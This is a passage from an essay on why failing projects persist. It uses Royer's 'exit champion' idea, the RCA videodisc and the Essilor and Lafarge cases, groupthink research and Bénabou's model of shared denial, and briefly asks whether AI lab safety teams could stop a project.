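# True believers and exit champions: how shared belief keeps doomed projects alive, and whether AI safety teams can stop one

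## What is an exit champion, and what problem is the role meant to solve?

An exit champion is a person inside a project who collects evidence on whether it can work and, if it cannot, argues for ending it. The term comes from *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill*, by the management researcher Isabelle Royer (Harvard Business Review, February 2003). Royer asked why companies keep funding new products long after signs of failure appear. She concluded that the people in charge sincerely believe in the product and strengthen that belief in one another, so the project tends to continue until somebody tests the belief and acts on the result.

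### RCA's videodisc

Royer's opening example is SelectaVision, a videodisc player that the American electronics company RCA sold in the early 1980s. The machine worked much like a record player. In *Slipped Disc*, a report for Time magazine, Koepp (1984) writes that a diamond needle picked up picture and sound from the grooves of a plastic disc spinning at 450 revolutions a minute. Owners could play films on their television sets but could not record.

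RCA built its first prototype in 1970, when some experts already thought the technology obsolete. By 1977, videocassette recorders were getting better and digital technology was on the horizon. RCA launched the player anyway in 1981. Buyers were lukewarm, but the company still developed new models and invested in production capacity. By the time it gave up in 1984, it had lost $580 million.

The commercial reasons behind that figure were falling recorder prices and cheap cassette rentals. In 1981, Koepp reported, the disc player cost $500 and a cassette recorder typically cost $1,000. Recorder prices then fell as low as $300, and RCA could not draw buyers away even after cutting its cheapest player to $199. Discs cost about half as much as cassettes, but that advantage disappeared when shops began renting out films on cassette for as little as a dollar a day. RCA had expected to sell 500,000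 players in the first year, but sold only 550,000 in three years.

In *RCA Defends Timing of Videodisk Canceling*, Salmans (1984) reported in The New York Times that some industry analysts thought RCA's decision to cancel its videodisk was long overdue. Thornton Bradshaw, RCA's chief executive, disagreed. He said the problems had been gathering for two years, but until a few months earlier "they were never strong enough to tell us that it wouldn't eventually work." Hardly any evidence about a new product can show that it will never work, so a manager who waits for such evidence may wait for years while the losses mount.

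Bradshaw had a better case than Royer's summary suggests. Royer writes that all of RCA's competitors had abandoned videodisc research by 1977, but Koepp found Pioneer and Magnavox still selling laser-based disc players in 1984. Cassette recorders were selling poorly when Bradshaw became chairman in 1981. RCA had also waited years for consumers to accept a product once before. According to Margaret Graham's *The Business of Research*, a history of the project for which RCA gave her inside access, consumers did not welcome colour television between 1954 and 1960, but it then grew into a $3 billion industry and the mainstay of RCA's consumer business. Executives who remembered those years could easily see slow sales as the first stage of a success.

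So the evidence against SelectaVision was mixed both in 1970 and at the launch. It became hard to dispute only once the price advantage had gone, which suggests that RCA continued for too long by closer to two years than fourteen. Even so, RCA was facing another annual loss of $100 million when it finally stopped.

### The usual explanations

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people keep investing in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Ungvarsky (2021), in *Escalation of commitment*, traces the idea to the psychologist Barry Staw, who argued in 1976 that people who help to decide on a project often become too invested in its success to let it go. One standard explanation is self-justification. Stopping would mean admitting a mistake, so the person who made the decision spends more in the hope of proving it right. Another is that people are swayed by sunk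 costs, money already spent that they can't recover. Suppose a company has spent $50 million on a product, and finishing it would cost $10 million and bring in $6 million. Finishing would lose another $4 million, and the $50 million shouldn't affect the decision, but people feel that stopping would waste it. Career incentives also discourage stopping. A manager who reverses course risks their reputation, and an article from Copenhagen Business School describes strong incentives to succeed and few or none to stop.

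Self-justification works best as an explanation when the person who started a project also decides whether it continues. That was not the case at RCA, where the project survived several changes of top management with what Graham calls "tenacity". Edgar Griffiths, the chairman who launched the player, was not keen on risk and would not have chosen it as his first large one. Bradshaw, who succeeded him four months after the launch, knew the project from his nine years on the board. It was hardly his own idea, but he kept it going for almost three years.

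Commitment was steadier lower down, in RCA's research laboratories, whose managers Graham describes as "wholly committed sponsors" of a video player from the 1960s on. In a harsher memoir on the enthusiasts' site CED Magic, a participant writes that the heads of the consumer electronics and record divisions were happy to stay out of it, that nobody criticised the chief executive's pet project, and that the researchers lived in "a dream world of their own making". Graham's account is more complicated, since several product divisions preferred their own video players. Both accounts, though, describe a conviction shared by a group, which one executive's pride does little to explain.

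### Sincere belief

*Por qué es tan difícil matar un mal proyecto* (Royer, 2003), the Spanish edition of Royer's article, starts with the group. Royer, then an assistant professor at the Université Paris-Dauphine, had spent two years studying documents and testimony about two products that large French companies developed and then abandoned, a spectacle lens at Essilor and an industrial additive at Lafarge.

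From interviews and papers of the time, she found that most of the organisation in each case wanted to believe the project would eventually succeed. She did not think the managers were incompetent, and she rejected the idea that the original promoters were keeping a dead project alive to justify their first recommendation. Bureaucratic inertia did not fit either, because it would suggest rigid procedures and controls, and those on both projects had been too lax.

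She agrees with the older research that escalation is not a sign of incompetence, a point Ungvarsky also makes. She disagrees with it about what the manager privately thinks. A manager who is saving face suspects that the project has failed and hides the suspicion, while one who believes in the project sees the same bad news as one more problem to fix on the way to success. Both will ask for another year and more money, so they look alike from outside. Bradshaw's remark about evidence that was "never strong enough" could have come from either.

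The face-saver and the believer would need different treatment. A company can help the face-saver by promising that nobody will be blamed, or by giving the decision to a colleague who has nothing to defend. The promise doesn't help with the believer, who doesn't think there is anything to be blamed for, and a new decision-maker doesn't help much if that person also believes in the project. Better evidence might help, together with prior agreement on which results would count as failure.

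The two theories overlap more than Royer suggests. Ungvarsky's summary of the escalation research also mentions wishful perception, as when a struggling shopkeeper dwells on a few good days and discounts the bad ones. Royer mainly adds a social explanation, in which conviction spreads among colleagues and reaches the managers responsible for deciding whether to continue funding.

### Champions, believers and sceptics

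The conviction usually starts with a project champion, a person who promotes a new project, wins resources for it and stakes their reputation on it. Management writers had admired such people for forty years. The idea goes back to Donald Schön's 1963 article *Champions for Radical New Inventions*, which examined why inventors struggled to sell truly new products to the American military, and why military and business organisations resisted them. According to Smith's *The Politics of Innovation*, Schön cited some fifteen major innovations in which an individual had played a pivotal part. New products upset established skills and habits, and the committees that screen them ask for figures on future benefits, which are hard to produce for a really new product. Committees may therefore reject a good idea unless someone with unusual conviction and persistence takes it up.

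The Sony Walkman, one of Smith's cases, shows how valuable that conviction can be. In 1979 Sony's engineers and marketing staff doubted that anyone would buy a tape player that could not record, and its accountants worried about the price. Sales in the first three months seemed to prove the doubters right. But Akio Morita, Sony's chairman, had pushed the product through regardless, and the first model sold 1.5 million units in two years. (Smith calls a backer this senior a "godfather" and keeps "champion" for people lower down.) Two years after the Walkman, RCA launched another machine that could play but not record. Its early sales were also slow, but this time the same objection was right.

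Later research has mostly looked at champions' virtues. *Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations*, a 2018 review of 85 articles by Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues, counted twenty that stressed champions' enthusiasm and sixteen that stressed confidence in their mission and abilities. It also noted a lack of research on champions' negative traits.

Royer had written about the harm such confidence can do. She calls the project champion the original true believer. A true believer is a person whose confidence in a project no longer responds to evidence against it. She uses the term "collective belief" when most of the people who control a project are convinced it will eventually succeed. A company can overrule a single true believer, but collective belief is harder to deal with because the people who would do the overruling share it.

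Companies already have some defences against this. One is the stage gate, a planned review at which a project must meet criteria before it receives more money. Royer favours such reviews but observes that enthusiastic managers can leave the criteria vague or ignore the results. Another is the devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a proposal whatever their own view. An adviser quoted in the Journal of Accountancy wants every project team to have one, as "a clearly defined role". Royer asks more of an exit champion, who must look for hard evidence and then act on it.

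She advised companies to put some sceptics on the team from the start, to set clear reviews and stick to them, and to recognise the exit champion as a distinct role that someone in the organisation may take up. She doubted that senior managers could simply appoint one. The role has since become the article's selling point, and a later Harvard Business Review guide reprinted it as *Your Initiative Needs an "Exit Champion"*.

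Her boldest claim is that failing projects rarely stop without such a person. The SelectaVision case gives it little support. Salmans reported "intensive studies" and a unanimous vote by RCA's board, but named nobody who had pushed to end the project against resistance, though someone may have done so privately. The case illustrates the problem much better than the solution, so the argument for exit champions depends on what happened at the two French companies.

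### The question for AI companies

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They employ safety teams, which test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards or advise on release. They also publish safety frameworks, which are rules for which test results require particular safeguards or a halt. On paper, this looks much like a stage gate that includes sceptics. But a critic at RCA only had to show that the product would not make money, whereas a safety team may have to oppose a model as dangerous even though it works well and customers want it. Can such a team persuade a lab to stop a project? If so, does it stop the release of one model or the effort to build ever stronger ones?

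## What happened at Essilor and Lafarge?

Essilor, the world's largest maker of corrective lenses, pursued its lens from 1979 to 1990. Lafarge, the largest producer of building materials, pursued its additive from 1985 to 1992. Royer had documents from the time as well as interviews. The documents matter because people who have watched a project fail may wrongly remember having doubted it all along, while a forecast written in 1980 still shows what the company expected then. She identifies the managers only by their jobs, so an outsider can check little of what they told her.

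Royer's research probably grew out of her doctorate. According to iaelyon School of Management's *CV I. Royer* (2020), she defended a thesis in January 1999 on how companies escalate and withdraw their commitment to new products. A paper drawn from it, "Stopping-Champions of Failing Projects", won an Academy of Management award in 2001, so she seems to have first called the exit champion a "stopping-champion". If the two French cases come from the thesis, she spoke to the participants within a decade of each project's end.

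### Essilor's glass-and-plastic lens

Essilor had good reason to trust its researchers. It had invented the Varilux progressive lens in 1959, which works like a bifocal but has no visible dividing line. From 1974 it worked on a composite of glass and plastic that was light, hard to break or scratch, and photochromic (it darkened in the sun).

No single material offered all of that. Glass resists scratches but breaks easily, as NASA's *Sunglass Lens* explains. Plastic lenses typically weigh half as much but often scratch even with careful handling. Since 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required all sunglass and prescription lenses to resist shattering, and American opticians had moved towards plastic. But every plastic then known to darken in sunlight lost the ability with repeated use. A lens that combined glass and plastic might have had the strengths of both.

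Joining the glass and plastic was the hard part. Gulati, Smith and Spycher (1981) explained why in *Lightweight laminated photochromic lenses*, a patent they filed in March 1979 for Corning, the American company that supplied the glass for Essilor's lens. For each degree of temperature change, the usual lens plastic expands or shrinks more than ten times as much as glass. If a lens 70 millimetres across cools by 40 degrees Celsius, the plastic on its own would shrink by about 0.28 millimetres and the glass by less than 0.03. Once they are glued together, neither can move freely, and the strain cracks the glass or pulls the layers apart. This can happen even while a new lens is cooling after manufacture.

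They wrote that there was "at present no commercially successful product" of this kind. They proposed to bury the glass between two layers of plastic and to use a soft glue that gives a little. So before Essilor made its first lens, specialists knew the main danger but thought they could overcome it. They had not ruled out what Essilor was trying to make.

#### From the test lens to the launch, 1979–1982

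In the summer of 1979, an Essilor researcher offered to make a lens from the composite. The head of research took a personal interest and ordered a test lens, which was ready two days later. News spread quickly through the company. The head of research won approval for further studies, and the chief executive helped choose the managers who would oversee them. Many of these managers had worked together on Varilux and other successes.

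The test lens proved that Essilor could make one, but not what thousands would cost or whether the layers would hold for years. Questions on both points came up early. The director of research and manufacturing (a different person from the head of research) asked whether the product was viable at all. He was involved only because he supervised the manager of the plant that would make the lens. Nobody took much notice because, as one colleague told Royer, he was always sceptical. Layers often separate in composites of any kind, and Essilor could have tested for that even if it was fair to give less weight to an objection from someone who objects to everything.

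Essilor did no market research at the start, as it had done none for Varilux. Its staff extrapolated from sales of other Essilor products to forecast that the lens would sell about 40 million units a year by 1985. In April 1980 the company approved development and set the launch for the end of 1981.

The first serious warning came in September 1980, when Corning reported that passing the FDA's test of resistance to breakage was proving harder than expected. Essilor's staff calculated that, if this continued, sales in 1985 would reach only 10 million lenses. The project went ahead, which was defensible at that point because 10 million lenses a year would still have been a large business. But expected sales had fallen by three-quarters after one report from a supplier, and Royer does not report that anyone re-examined where the remaining quarter would come from.

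Trials in January 1981 found more faults, including a tendency for the lens to break when it was being fitted into a frame. The researchers were confident of a solution, although Essilor later decided to promise opticians replacements. To keep to its timetable, the company also cancelled some tests and substituted shorter, less reliable ones. It cut one test of the lens's durability from two years to six months. Long-term evidence was especially important because the lens was known to be at risk of coming apart, but the planned launch was only twenty months after the approval of development, so even a two-year test begun on the day of approval would have finished too late.

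Essilor built the production facilities anyway and started trial manufacture. It then discovered that production costs were twice the projection, which would make the lens up to six times as expensive as an ordinary one.

Essilor launched the lens in June 1982, about six months late. Its president sent a sample to the French industry minister, and one researcher put a prototype in the attic to show his son one day how people innovate. But opticians complained about the price and the trouble of fitting the lens. Essilor had expected to sell 200,000 by the end of the year, a figure limited only by what the factory could make, but it sold 20,000. The layers also started to separate, as the early questions had suggested they might.

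These results shocked the people on the project, but one of them told Royer that they had still known failure was impossible. Another manager had doubts but kept them to himself. The optimists pointed out that Varilux had also sold slowly at first, because wearers had found it hard to get used to. The comparison was weaker than it looked, because wearers can get used to a progressive lens but not to one that comes apart, and an optician who keeps breaking expensive lenses has a good reason to stop ordering them.

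#### Two more versions, 1985–1988

Essilor brought out a second version in 1985 to stop the layers separating, but it didn't work. Sales fell below 15,000 a year, at a point when the original forecast had been for 40 million.

A modified composite solved the separation problem in 1986, but opticians still found the lens difficult to fit. This time Essilor said it would commit to a third version only if the researchers first solved the fitting problem. They worked on it for another year and failed. The head of research then argued to the executive committee that the third version should go ahead because the separation problem was fixed. Essilor launched it in 1987. In 1988 it sold 50,000 lenses, an improvement on 1985 but only one eight-hundredth of the original annual forecast.

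By then the believers could point to an achievement on separation, a persistent fault across the industry. *Laminated glass lenses* (Fretz, 1994), a Corning patent first filed in August 1987, reported that earlier glass-and-plastic lenses had separated under changes of temperature or high humidity. Essilor had apparently fixed this in its own lens a year before that filing. Having solved its worst technical problem after seven years, the team could sincerely expect to solve the next one. But the fix did nothing about the price or the American test, and the executive committee had accepted it in place of progress on the fault it had told the team to fix.

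#### The end, 1989–1990

In the spring of 1989, retirements and a reorganisation of research and production brought four new managers to the project. One was a new head of research, who replaced the lens's main champion and had finished his own assessment by September. Sales were still low, and the lens had not passed the FDA's tests, so Essilor could not sell it in the United States. Developing a full range of products, including a progressive version, could double what the company had already spent. He recommended abandoning the project.

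Top management rejected the advice but ordered a thorough evaluation. The financial part found, as everyone expected, that the lens was making no money. More damaging was a new marketing study, which estimated that even if Essilor fixed every quality problem, the lens could sell only 1.5 million units a year, so it would never be very profitable. In September 1990, with quality problems unsolved and no hope of passing the American tests, Essilor stopped research immediately and decided to end production within a year.

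The project had cost 300 million francs, more than $50 million at the time, and exactly ten years had passed since Corning's warning. Essilor did not define how scratch-resistant the lens should be until 1990. By then it had sold the lens for eight years, with scratch resistance as a main selling point, without a standard for judging whether it fell short.

Royer's account leaves out that by 1990 Essilor and the American company PPG were preparing to make a plastic lens that darkened in the sun. Their Transitions plant in Florida began production in early 1991, according to ABDO's *History of Transitions Optical* (2019), from the website of a British opticians' association. Transitions put light-sensitive dyes into the surface of a plastic lens and sealed them under a hard coating, because oxygen tended to stop them changing colour. The coating slowed the wear that had kept earlier photochromic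 plastics off the market, and the lens needed no glass. Essilor's managers presumably had this in mind when they judged the composite. A rival product of their own could have lowered the estimate of 1.5 million and would have made the composite easier to give up, so they may already have been more willing to drop it when the new head of research challenged it.

Corning kept working on composite lenses. *Composite ophthalmic lenses* (Firtion, Henry and colleagues, 1994), a patent with a French filing date of July 1991, proposed a more elastic glue. It also explained that a frame usually grips the plastic part of the lens and keeps it from widening in the heat, so the lens bulges and the strain at its edges rises. This may be a different fault from the breakages that opticians reported to Essilor, but the patent shows that competent engineers still thought a glass-and-plastic lens possible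 after Essilor had given up. Essilor stopped because it could not sell the lens at a profit, and it had no proof that the lens could never work.

### Lafarge's gypsum crystals

Lafarge's project started in early 1985 with research on how gypsum, a mineral it used in building materials, forms crystals. The engineering manager of the gypsum division concluded that the crystals could replace the ground minerals that manufacturers normally added to paper and paint. An internal projection put potential sales at 400 million francs a year, then about $40 million. Lafarge had usually grown by buying other companies, and the project was a chance to show that it could build a new business from its own research.

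The engineering manager began with paper. Papermakers add a filler to their raw material to improve properties such as opacity and texture. Aussedat Rey, a major paper producer, agreed to join as a partner. The engineering manager and the division's operations director then asked Lafarge's top management for support and got it.

Early results showed that the crystals were better than other fillers in several ways and also looked useful for making plastics, and Aussedat Rey decided to pay for more experiments. Those experiments showed that the filler tended to clog some papermaking machines. It was also too dilute, which made it fairly expensive to use. The researchers expected to fix both problems, and top management approved the development of products for paper, paint and plastics, with a launch in 1990.

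The papermaker Aussedat Rey ran its first production trial of the filler in December 1987. The trial was a technical success, though Aussedat Rey still wanted a more concentrated filler. Lafarge's people heard mainly the good news, and unofficial estimates of annual sales rose two and a half times, to 1 billion francs (about $190 million). But Lafarge itself projected that the paper filler would probably not make a profit by itself, though the full range should. No other product in the range had got past the laboratory.

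#### A factory with conditions, 1988–1990

The operations director wanted to start production in 1990, so he needed money to enlarge the factory in 1989. Top management considered the request at the end of 1988. It knew nobody had yet tested the more concentrated filler, so it approved the money with conditions. Before Lafarge paid out any of it, the team had to verify that the manufacturing process worked in the pilot workshop, that the quality was right and that customers accepted the product.

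These questions were sensible but, as Royer points out, vague. "Customers accept it" could mean that one friendly partner was willing to keep testing, or that several papermakers had agreed to buy at a stated price.

The team was delighted with the provisional approval. Only the new manager of mineral fillers spoke against it. Lafarge had hired this manager from a consumer products company for another job, but added the manager to the project because it was struggling to find someone with experience of minerals and projects. The manager worried about the remaining technical problems, especially after a concentrated version of the filler did badly in a new test at Aussedat Rey. Colleagues kept answering that the manager had no experience with industrial products. The manager stopped asking questions and eventually resigned.

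This dismissal was less justified than the one at Essilor. Someone from consumer goods might well misjudge an industrial process, but they wouldn't need industrial experience to see that a failed test at the customer's own plant bore directly on two of the three conditions.

Aussedat Rey, meanwhile, was losing interest. It repeatedly postponed new trials and later ended the partnership because the filler was too expensive. Quality and customer acceptance both looked a long way off. Project members nevertheless gave a presentation to top management, which approved the plant. Lafarge's executives later admitted that they had not followed their own criteria. One manager had thought at the time that the test results were probably too thin to justify building the plant, but he was eager to proceed and said nothing.

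The plant opened in September 1990, the same month Essilor gave up its lens. A few weeks later, at the annual meeting of Lafarge's researchers, the filler's developers and their bosses presented the project as a successful example of internal research. But the plant stood idle. The laboratory had no product ready to manufacture, and Lafarge could find no customer or partner willing to pay for more trials.

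#### The task force and the partial halt, 1991–1992

Around this time the operations director, one of the project's champions, left Lafarge because of ill health. His successor, who had held the same post in another division, set up a task force to formally assess whether the project could work. The task force had little information to work with. Lafarge had done a preliminary market study but had never updated it, even though the filler would now probably lack some of the features originally planned.

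In April 1991, the task force confirmed that the paper filler would not be profitable by itself. It estimated that Lafarge would need another two years and 30 million francs, about $5.3 million, just to get the other products ready for pilot tests. The new operations director recommended ending the project.

Most of the team accepted the facts, but many rejected the recommendation. Top management stopped work on the paper filler but let research continue on a coating for paper and on products for plastics. Royer treats this compromise as a first defeat for the exit champion. The compromise had some logic, though, because the projections since 1988 had placed the profits in the wider range of products, which was still untried. A trial of the coating at the end of 1991 gave mediocre results and little hope of better ones. Early in 1992 Lafarge sold the plant and stopped the whole project, after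 spending 150 million francs (almost $30 million) over seven years.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table sets the two companies' expectations beside what happened, using Royer's figures.

| Project | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Essilor: launch | End of 1981 | June 1982 |
| Essilor: sales by the end of 1982 | 200,000 lenses | 20,000 |
| Essilor: yearly sales by 1985 | 40 million at first; 10 million after Corning's warning | Under 15,000 |
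| Essilor: yearly sales if every fault were fixed | 1.5 million, in the final marketing study | 50,000 in 1988, with faults remaining |
| Essilor: production cost | The original projection | Twice the projection |
| Lafarge: yearly sales | 400 million francs in 1985; 1 billion after the first trial | No product ready to manufacture when the plant opened |
| Lafarge: range for 1990 | Products for paper, paint and plastics | Only the paper filler got past the laboratory |
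| Lafarge: new plant | Production from 1990 | Opened in September 1990, stood idle, sold in early 1992 |

Forecasts for new products are often wrong, so the managers' response to corrections is better evidence of their judgment than the size of the errors. Essilor's staff cut their forecast by three-quarters in 1980, but the company continued as before. At Lafarge, the unofficial forecast rose while the partner was still asking for a different product.

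At both companies, someone raised the main objection years before the project ended. The director at Essilor asked about viability roughly ten years before the company stopped, and the manager at Lafarge spoke up about three years before. The two people who ended the projects had each taken over a departing champion's job, one after a reorganisation and the other after an illness. They also had standing with top management that the earlier doubters lacked.

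Much of the evidence in the final reviews was old. Essilor had known for years about the weak sales and the American tests, and Lafarge's projections had already cast doubt on the paper filler's profits in 1988. The reviews added estimates of what success would be worth or how much more it would cost. Believers could promise to fix faults, but that promise was no use against a study that estimated a market of only 1.5 million lenses even if Essilor fixed everything, or against an estimate that Lafarge would need another two years and 30 million francs before the pilot tests began.

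Members of the teams told Royer that without these two newcomers the projects would probably have gone on for months or even years. Even with them, Essilor took another year to stop after its new head of research advised it to, and Lafarge took most of a year.

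## How does shared conviction crowd out doubt?

Royer attributes the long delays at Essilor and Lafarge to how belief in a project grows. It starts as the champion's hunch and spreads to most of the people who control the money. By then, people find it hard to voice doubts, and some find it hard even to keep them.

### From one champion to a whole company

The champion's certainty spreads faster if the champion has charisma, a record that colleagues trust and many contacts in the company. The speed also depends on the organisation.

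A champion's strong reputation can persuade people who have never met the champion and know little about the project. Two members of Lafarge's team admitted to Royer that they couldn't really assess the new product's potential and had taken the word of one of its champions, who had described it as a winner. People in large companies constantly have to rely on one another's expertise, but this makes support easy to overcount. An executive who heard favourable opinions of the product from ten colleagues might have been hearing one person's opinion repeated.

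Belief spreads even more easily when people want it to be true. Both products served a company-wide aim, since Essilor prided itself on its research and Lafarge wanted to grow without buying other firms. Royer found that people also had private hopes for the products. Some people at Essilor thought the lens would get rid of competitors for good, and others hoped it would protect jobs in the lens factories as plastic became more popular. Essilor was formed by merging Essel, which made glass lenses, and Silor, which made plastic ones. The two halves still competed, so some senior executives liked the idea of a product that needed both materials. At Lafarge, some people wanted a better reputation for research, while others saw a way to move beyond building materials.

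Supporters didn't have to share the same hopes. A manager who wanted to save jobs and an executive who wanted to unite the company could both back the lens, and each could take the other's support as a sign that the lens was good. Their different reasons also made the project hard to argue against. Proof that the lens would never drive out competitors would have meant little to someone who wanted it to help the merger.

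### How the doubters fell silent

Project teams often select themselves, because people who already like the idea volunteer. At both French companies, top management strengthened this tendency by choosing committed supporters. Some members of Essilor's team had been friends for 20 years, and strong criticism might have put those friendships at risk. Royer thinks such teams can work together too smoothly. People who know each other less well misunderstand one another and have to explain themselves, which occasionally reveals a problem.

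The two early critics stopped asking questions after their colleagues dismissed them. The team then appeared unanimous, which made each member more confident, including those who might have spoken up if someone else had done so first.

The Essilor manager who kept his doubts to himself after the poor sales of 1982 soon forgot them, because everybody around him seemed convinced. He was recalling a passing state of mind years later, so his memory is weak evidence. But his is the only case in Royer's account of a doubter becoming a believer again, and it happened without anyone having to argue with him.

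Fear, rather than shared conviction, often keeps people silent. An article from Copenhagen Business School describes how staff can come to feel safer saying nothing than reporting a problem, although some still speak up because they worry about harm to others. But Royer doesn't report that the Essilor manager feared for his job, and eagerness kept the Lafarge manager from mentioning the thin evidence for the factory.

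### Bad results and vague standards

Setbacks can make believers work harder. Essilor kept making far more of the lenses than it could sell, because the people on the project believed success would follow the product's failure in the market. They were also fond of it. One manager remembered an early version as a beautiful thing and a dream come true. Another, recalling a setback during development, told Royer that the team had not dared to ask whether to stop, because it would have been too hard.

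Some Essilor managers blamed weak early sales on the layers separating, a defect they expected to fix soon. But most of the market did not know about the defect, so it could hardly have put buyers off.

Belief also weakened the checks that might have corrected it. Large companies usually have effective controls for decisions such as buying another firm, but Royer observes that they can easily forget to set them up for a project that seems destined for great success. Essilor had clear procedures for testing lenses, but it skipped some and disregarded bad results from others. According to one manager, everybody took the launch for granted, and the only question was when it would happen.

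Royer describes a loop in which decision-makers who believe in a project don't insist on clear criteria for judging it. Without those criteria, the results are ambiguous, which leaves room for wishful thinking. The wishful thinking strengthens their belief, and the project continues.

Essilor's decision to cut its durability test from two years to six months shows how the loop can work. Suppose, for illustration, that managers are 70% sure a lens is durable, and that a durable lens passes either test 95% of the time. A lens that will eventually fall apart passes the two-year test only 20% of the time, but it passes the six-month test 80% of the time because most of the damage comes later. Passing the two-year test should raise the managers' confidence from 70% to 92%, while passing the six-month test should raise it only to 73%.

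With these numbers, the short test also produces a failure only about one time in ten, compared with more than one time in four for the long test. Managers who record only a "pass" get the same reassurance from either test, even though the short one provides almost no information, and a sceptic has no failed test to cite.

The lack of a scratch standard also protected the belief. For eight years after the launch, nobody had defined how much scratching counted as a failure, so any number of complaints could be dismissed as normal wear.

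Royer argued in an earlier article, *Les procédures décisionnelles et le développement de nouveaux produits* (2002), that decisions about a new product tend to become more rational as it develops. Early on, information is scarce and people resist the innovation, so persuasion and internal politics matter a great deal, but they matter less as information comes in. In the loop, however, the company spends money but usable information doesn't build up, so a project in its eighth year can still depend on persuasion as if it were in its first.

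Vague standards can't explain everything, though. The American breakage test was a clear standard that Essilor couldn't soften, and the lens never passed it. A fall from 200,000 expected sales to 20,000 isn't ambiguous either. People carried on despite clear bad news in both cases, so something else must have helped them persist.

### Groupthink and private doubt

The best-known explanation is groupthink, an idea the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1972 after studying American foreign policy decisions, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam war. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so badly that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. The danger is greatest when members are under stress and the group has little contact with outside experts, no regular method for comparing options, and a leader who pushes for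 one answer.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. The group feels invulnerable, explains away warnings, takes its own morality for granted and stereotypes outsiders. Members put pressure on dissenters, censor themselves and mistake the resulting silence for unanimity. Some also act as "mindguards", who protect the group from unwelcome information. Several of these symptoms fit the French companies. Essilor's team "knew" that failure was impossible, and Lafarge's kept reminding its one critic that he or she came from consumer goods. Royer reports nothing about moral superiority or hostile outsiders, which matter more in a war than in the market for spectacles. The projects she studied also lasted for years and involved most of an organisation, whereas Janis mainly studied small groups of advisers.

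Researchers have found it hard to test Janis's theory of groupthink. He relied on case studies and, according to an article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, did not write about experiments or surveys. More than 20 years earlier, the article's author and Sally Fuller had argued that people used the word "groupthink" in at least four senses. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Groupthink* counts fewer than two dozen studies of the phenomenon itself between 1972 and 1998.

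One of them was a laboratory experiment that Callaway and Esser published in 1984, also called *Groupthink*. The researchers varied how cohesive the groups were and whether the groups had adequate decision procedures. Groups of intermediate cohesiveness made the best decisions. Highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst ones, and their members disagreed little. The support for Janis was mixed. It was also weaker than a result that follows directly from the original design, because it came from an analysis in which the researchers had redefined their categories of cohesiveness.

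Later reviews of groupthink theory were cautious. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) described a small but growing body of research and credited the theory with "considerable heuristic value", meaning that it had given researchers useful ideas to investigate. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that experiments had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, with mixed results.

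The full list of causes and symptoms remains largely unproven, but the 1984 result suggests that friendship is most dangerous in a team that also lacks a proper way of making decisions. This agrees with Royer's account of Essilor, where old friends worked without clear standards. The comparison is loose, though, because no laboratory group has 20 years of friendship behind it.

Groupthink is easy to confuse with pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt something but each assumes that the others don't. Suppose seven out of ten managers think a product will fail. Each of them hears no objections from the others, concludes that no one else has doubts, and stays quiet too. The company then continues with a product that most of its managers would drop. An anonymous vote would quickly reveal their doubts, but it wouldn't stop a project sustained by collective belief, because most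 people would sincerely vote to continue.

Royer's interviews point mainly to sincere belief. The Essilor manager of 1982 at first seems to be a case of pluralistic ignorance, because he had doubts and thought nobody shared them. But no one knows how many of his colleagues were in the same position. An anonymous vote might have revealed his doubts in the first few weeks, but not after he had forgotten them.

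Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) gives a more general reason to think that people in failing organisations often believe what they say. Someone who is only pretending to be confident should act differently in private. Yet employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never moved the money, though they could have done so at nearly any point. Employees of Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, still held 30% of its shares on its last day. Inertia may explain part of this, because many people never touch their pensions, but employees who secretly expected disaster would probably have sold more of their shares.

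Bénabou also points out that a boss who wants to know the truth can talk to people one at a time, so fear of the group shouldn't stop warnings from getting through. At Enron, a vice-president sent the chief executive a memo warning him, and he ignored it.

### Bénabou's model of shared denial

Bénabou wanted to explain how people can all receive the same clear bad news and all ignore it, and when one person's denial makes the next person's more likely. He left out persuasion, peer pressure and private information to see whether denial could spread without them.

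In his model, several people work on a joint project. Each can carry on, which counts as an effort of 1 and has a cost, or stop, which counts as 0. Each person's final payoff is:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ is the value of the project, which is high if the news is good and low if it is bad. The share of a person's payoff that depends on their own effort is α, and the rest, 1 − α, depends on what their colleagues do.

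People in the model also care about the future before it arrives. While they wait, they enjoy the hope of a good payoff or suffer the dread of a bad one, and a number s sets how strongly they feel this. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, each person's total is:

total = − cost of carrying on + s × expected payoff + actual payoff

When bad news comes, each person either faces it or denies it by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. The choice need not be conscious. People who face the news stop working, which saves them effort and prevents them from doing further damage, but they have to live with the thought of how their colleagues will harm them by carrying on. People in denial keep working and make matters a little worse, but they have hope in the meantime.

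Whether denial spreads depends on the value of the project after bad news. If that value is below zero, each person who carries on makes the others worse off. The more colleagues deny the bad news, the worse the truth becomes, and the more tempting it is to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

If the value is low but still above zero, the effect reverses. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff make ordinary loans to safe companies during a mild recession. The loans earn less than in a boom but are still worth making, so a colleague's excessive optimism benefits everyone, which makes the bad news easier to face. Bénabou calls this useful optimism group morale.

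#### The same news with two sets of colleagues

Suppose five managers share the results of a project equally, so that α is one fifth. If all five carry on, each gains 10 from a good project or loses 10 from a bad one. Each manager who carries on with a bad project therefore lowers the payoff of all five by 2. Working also lowers a manager's own payoff by 1. Before any news arrived, the chance of good news was 80%. Managers feel hope or dread equal to a quarter of the payoff they expect, and explaining the news away takes no effort.

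The news is bad, and four of the five face it and stop. If the fifth, Claire, faces it too, she neither gains nor loses anything. If she talks herself out of it, she loses 1 by continuing to work and eventually another 2 through her own persistence. In the meantime she looks forward to a payoff of 10, and that anticipation is worth 2.5 to her. Her total is −0.5, so she does better to face the news.

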